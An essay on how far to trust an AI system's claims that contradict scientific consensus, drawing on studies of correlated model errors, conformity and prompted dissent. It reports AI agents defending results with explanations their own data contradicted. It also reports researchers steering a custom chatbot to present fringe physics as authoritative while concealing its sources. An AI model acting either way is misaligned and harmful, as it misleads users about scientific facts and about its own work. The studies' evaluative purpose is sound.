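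## Whether the same markers help with an AI system's claims

If a biologist asks an AI system about a protein and the answer contradicts the textbooks, a proof checker such as Lean cannot verify it, and the experiment that would settle the question may take a year. Until then, the biologist can judge the answer only by a base rate and some markers, as a layperson would judge a human dissenter's claim.

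### Whether human dissenters are a fair reference class

The best reason to group dissenting AI systems with human dissenters is that both can be right only when the experts are wrong. AI systems also learned most of their science from what people wrote, so they probably share many human mistakes.

But human dissents go through a filter that AI claims can skip. A researcher usually spends months on an idea before deciding that it is worth arguing about with colleagues. An AI system can produce a hundred rival theories in an afternoon for anyone who asks. These extra rivals don't make the experts any more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where 5% of consensus claims were wrong, a rival's average chance of being right is at most 0.5% if there are ten incompatible rivals, and at most 0.05% if there are 100.

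AI systems also fail in different ways from human experts. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points out that they do not get tired and have no career to protect, which removes some of the usual causes of human error. However, a human expert who is asked about something beyond his knowledge often hesitates or contradicts himself, and Lange thinks AI systems lack these warning signs.

Lange suggests deferring to an AI system that has a well-established advantage unless the question is outside the area in which people have validated it, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, there is evidence of bias, or there is evidence the system probably did not consider. When a system contradicts a consensus, a comparably reliable authority nearly always disagrees with it. So on Lange's view, even a system that usually outperforms doctors does not deserve automatic deference when it contradicts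 nearly all of them, which seems right.

The system's own record would be a better reference class than human dissenters, because researchers can test a model on thousands of questions, which they could not do with Wegener. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a team that gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from published papers and asked, ten times for each, whether research had supported it. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025. But according to AcademicJobs' *Washington State University Study Exposes ChatGPT's Scientific Judgment Flaws*, it correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well it can tell that a plausible claim is false.

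*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Hinks, 2026) reports a harder test with 96,000 cases from three areas of biology. In each case, language models were given a series of real experimental results and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true. Without extra training, the models were underconfident and scored about as well as a forecaster who ignores the results and always gives the base rate.

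Records like these go out of date quickly because developers keep releasing new models. They also mostly cover ordinary questions, on which the experts are right. A user needs to know what share of a model's contrarian claims turn out to be true, but nobody seems to have measured that outside mathematics.

### Which markers carry over

Some markers work for people, if they work at all, because dissent is risky. A scientist who risks a career on a claim may have good private evidence for it. An AI system risks nothing and can repeat a claim as easily as drop it, so persistence, already a poor marker for people, is an even poorer one for AI systems.

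Other markers depend on independence or the content of the claim. The table lists the ten markers from the human cases and an eleventh, a correct new prediction.

| Marker | Value for an AI system's claim |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Very little, because it costs the system nothing |
| Ridicule | Very little, as with people |
| Relevant training | Very little, because the system has the same training when it is wrong |
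| Good earlier record | Useful if someone measured it on similar claims with the same model |
| Competent outside support | Useful from people who repeat the work, much less so from other copies |
| Several independent lines of evidence | Useful if they come from separate experiments |
| Effect clearer with better measurement | Useful |
| Workable mechanism | Very little, because models can produce one for almost anything |
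| Specific account of the experts' error | Useful only after someone checks it |
| Cheap, decisive test | The result is useful, but the system's willingness is not |
| Correct new prediction | Very useful if it was risky and nobody hid the failures |

Welcoming a decisive test is the marker that differs most between people and AI systems. It is a good sign in a person, but an AI system will usually propose a test whenever a user asks, however weak the claim is.

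A prediction also has to be new to the system, which was only partly true of the Google co-scientist's answer about bacterial DNA.

### Agreement between models

When a model gives the same surprising answer thirty times, the repetition may add little evidence, even if a user feels that thirty experts agree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a similar case in *Experts* (2001), in which a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. They are "merely his clones", so counting them adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Barnett, another philosopher, argues more generally that if it was certain in advance that a group would agree, its shared belief is worth only as much as one member's.

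Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not always true. He may be right about people, since a follower's agreement adds some evidence if the follower would have objected to an obvious mistake. With AI models, researchers can measure how much each extra opinion adds.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a part that all of a model's answers to that question share and a part that varies from one answer to the next. The correlation between two answers from the same model, ρ, was typically 0.906. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent answers that *N* answers are worth:

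effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For 30 answers, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by at least 74% if the errors had been independent and had no shared bias. Letting the copies debate made their answers much more alike but left the shared error almost unchanged.

Using different models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend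 to share more of their errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is still some evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who asked OpenAI models difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right for 48% of all the questions and for 52% of those where at least 80% of its answers agreed. The odds rose from 48:52 to 52:48, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For a smaller model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 58% to 72%, a ratio of about 1.9.

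The ratios come from older models answering exam questions, so they may not apply to a current model that contradicts a consensus. Still, they are based on actual counts, unlike the human markers.

A second model is also a weak substitute for a second reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' and human experts' criticisms of cancer research papers. The models tended to list the same limitations as one another, while the experts noticed different ones.

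*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about combining models, but finds that this improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. If a laboratory repeats the experiment and gets the same result, that should be much stronger evidence, because its measurements do not depend on the models' training.

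### Explanations that sound right

Marshall and Warren's specific account of the experts' error helped their case, but an AI system can write an equally specific one in seconds, whether or not it is true.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) showed how easy it is to make a chatbot argue for fringe science. The team chose ten papers on each of two physics topics from viXra, a website that hosts alternative theories. They uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal where they came from. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the team did not retrain the model.

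Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, the ordinary version of ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the altered version never scored above 2. The altered version accepted that the LIGO observatory had detected real signals, but said that physicists had mistaken them for ripples in spacetime. This argument has the form of a good dissent, since it accepts the data and explains where the experts went wrong.

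Collins and colleagues say there is no reason to think a layperson would notice the problem, and that the team members who were not physicists could not have noticed it without help. That is plausible, but they did not test it on lay readers. They also told the chatbot what to conclude, so the study shows that an AI system can argue fluently for a false claim but does not measure how often it does so without being told to.

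In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. He ran Claude Opus 4.6 on versions of this task 20 times and two Gemini models eight times in total. In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent reported a result that held up but defended it with an unrequested explanation that its own data contradicted.

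Three of the Claude agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They had measured how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, but at 25 metres the two shares were equal. When Eulig counted the light in the first billionth of a second, muons had the larger share at 10 metres, 37% against 17%. Electrons had seemed to produce the sharper burst only because they gave off much more light, and a few late arrivals stretched the event so that most of the light fell in its first quarter.

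Eulig says his sample is too small to show how common such failures are, and he classified the runs himself. But he suggests a useful check, which is to work out what the explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, and see whether the prediction holds. This caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required a comparison with a measurement already known to work, which would not be available for a real discovery. He designed both checks after seeing the failures, so they may do worse on new ones.

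The check can show that an explanation is wrong but can't prove it right. It still makes a fluent explanation testable, more like a prediction. Users can test an account of the experts' error in the same way. For example, if the account is that a classic study used the wrong stain, someone can find out which stain the study used.

### Whether models lean towards the expected answer

AI systems might be more credible dissenters if they rarely dissent, and some evidence suggests that they prefer conventional answers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the research questions from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked 26 models to propose hypotheses about these questions without seeing the ones in the papers. Then 6,749 of the scientists who had written the papers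 rated a selection of the models' ideas.

A separate program counted null hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. The human authors rarely proposed these, and every model, including systems that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so the models' training data contains few examples.

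This matters because the simplest dissent is often a null hypothesis, such as the claim that a standard treatment does nothing. But most null hypotheses do not contradict a consensus, so the study is only indirect evidence of conformity.

Scientists also considered an idea more likely to be true when it resembled their own, so a contrarian idea from an AI system would tend to get a low rating whether or not it was right. Asking another model for a rating is not much better, since no AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists'.

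*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested conformity more directly with a logic puzzle. Twelve laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report opposite results for the same experiment, exactly one of their records must be reversed. The model is given 24 such clues, which cannot all be true, and has to work out which records are reversed. One answer fits 23 of the clues, another fits 22, and no other answer fits more than 21.

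The team presented 48 of these puzzles in several ways. In one version they stated the clues directly. In another they wrote the clues as laboratory reports, with results arranged so that the answer fitting 22 clues matched what biologists would expect. A third version used similar reports, but biologists' expectations no longer favored that answer.

| Model and version | Best-supported answer | Runner-up | Other |
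|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clues stated directly | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, reports favouring the runner-up | 13 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, neutral reports | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clues stated directly | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reports favouring the runner-up | 31 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, neutral reports | 37 | 9 | 2 |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the puzzle, but it usually chose the biologically expected answer when one was available. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed much less between the two kinds of report, and the difference could have been due to chance. Opus 5 improved to 44 out of 48 when the prompt included an instruction to set the problem out formally and a note that two laboratories had performed each experiment.

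The two answers differed by only one clue, and a biologist with good background knowledge might reasonably prefer the expected answer and distrust one odd report. Zeevi and colleagues accept that following the clues more closely is not necessarily better science. But the instructions allowed for only one faulty comparison, and the expected answer left two clues unsatisfied. The reports were also artificial, and an AI model helped decide which results counted as expected.

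Someone who wants a model to detect that a consensus is wrong should therefore give it the evidence in a plain, structured form. Otherwise, the model may raise no objection simply because the standard answer sounds right.

### Prompted and unprompted dissent

A model's disagreement with experts may seem more significant if the model usually agrees with them. Political scientists have made a similar argument about advisers. Building on work by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. For example, when an adviser who usually supports military action advises against it, the leader learns that something is seriously wrong with the plan.

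This works with an AI system only if the system dissents more often when the experts are wrong than when they are right, which means its dissent has a likelihood ratio above 1. Some invented rates show why conformity alone is not enough.

| Kind of model | Dissents when experts are wrong | Dissents when experts are right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually conforms but responds to strong evidence | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
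| Usually conforms but dissents at random | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Dissents often | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Dissents because the user told it to | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The models in the top two rows both seem conformist to their users, but only the first model's dissent is informative. The results from Zeevi and colleagues cannot show which row describes Claude Opus 5. When the reports favoured the runner-up, the model gave a different answer 14 times, and 13 of those were the best-supported answer. But the expected answer was always the weaker one in those puzzles. To find out how often the model dissents wrongly, researchers would also need puzzles in which the expected answer has the best support.

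The ChatGPT study comes closer, although most of its hypotheses were not consensus claims. ChatGPT rejected 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, the share of supported hypotheses it wrongly rejected depends on how many of the hypotheses were supported. If 20% were unsupported, it rejected about 4% of the supported ones, which made it about 4 times as likely to reject an unsupported hypothesis as a supported one. If only 10% were unsupported, it rejected about 13% of the supported ones, and the ratio falls to 1.3. So a rejection from ChatGPT was some evidence that a hypothesis was unsupported, but possibly only weak evidence.

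In a more encouraging example, Eulig included a false statement about the particles in the instructions for some runs of his experiment, and all five Claude agents rejected it after looking at their data. They were contradicting only their instructions, not a scientific consensus, and one of them later defended a false explanation of its own. Still, the result suggests that unprompted dissent deserves the most attention when the system has new data relevant to the question.

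Prompted dissent is different because a model asked for the best case against a theory will usually supply one, whether the theory is true or false. The arguments may still be good, and someone can check them, but the fact that the model made them is not evidence against the theory. The fringe chatbots are an extreme case of prompted dissent, and their users would not have seen the instructions behind the answers.

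Many cases fall between prompted and unprompted dissent. A question such as "What are scientists hiding about this?" invites dissent without openly asking for it. Repeating a question can also produce dissent. If a model dissents at random 1% of the time, someone who asks it the same question 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one dissenting answer. If that person posts only that answer online, it will look unprompted.

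A user can check for some of this by asking a neutral question several times, each in a new conversation without the earlier documents, and counting all the answers. If the dissent disappears, the prompt or chance probably produced it. If it remains, it is more interesting but not necessarily true, because a quirk of the model's training could still be responsible.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes a claim that contradicts a consensus in biology, and such claims have a 1% chance of being right, or prior odds of 1 to 99. The system maintains the claim when the user objects, and most of its repeated runs agree. Later, a laboratory confirms a new prediction that follows from the claim. The likelihood ratios below are invented, although the 1.5 for agreement between runs is within the range that Ding's figures imply.

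| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| The model persists | 1.2 | 1.2 : 99 | 1.2% |
| Repeated runs agree | 1.5 | 1.8 : 99 | 1.8% |
| A new prediction succeeds | 20 | 36 : 99 | 27% |

Persistence and agreement together raise the chance that the claim is right only to about 2%. Even that is too high, because the two markers are not independent. A model that gives the same answer in most runs will probably also repeat it when a user objects. Nearly all of the increase comes from the successful prediction, and even with it the claim is more likely to be wrong than right.

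The ratio of 20 applies if the laboratory tested just one prediction, and that prediction had an 80% chance of succeeding if the claim were true but only a 4% chance if it were false. An AI system can easily produce 25 predictions. If the claim is false and each prediction independently has a 4% chance of succeeding, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. If the claim is true, at least one success is almost certain. Someone who hears only that a prediction succeeded should therefore use a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 20, which leaves the claim with about a 3% chance of being true. The researchers can prevent this by writing down every prediction before testing any of them and reporting all the results.

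The prediction also affects whether a larger test is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a decisive test costs $1 million and the discovery is worth $50 million. If the claim has a 1.8% chance of being right, the test returns about $900,000 on average, slightly less than it costs. At 27%, it returns more than $13 million. If checking the prediction costs only a few thousand dollars, a funder should pay for that first and run the expensive test only if the prediction succeeds.
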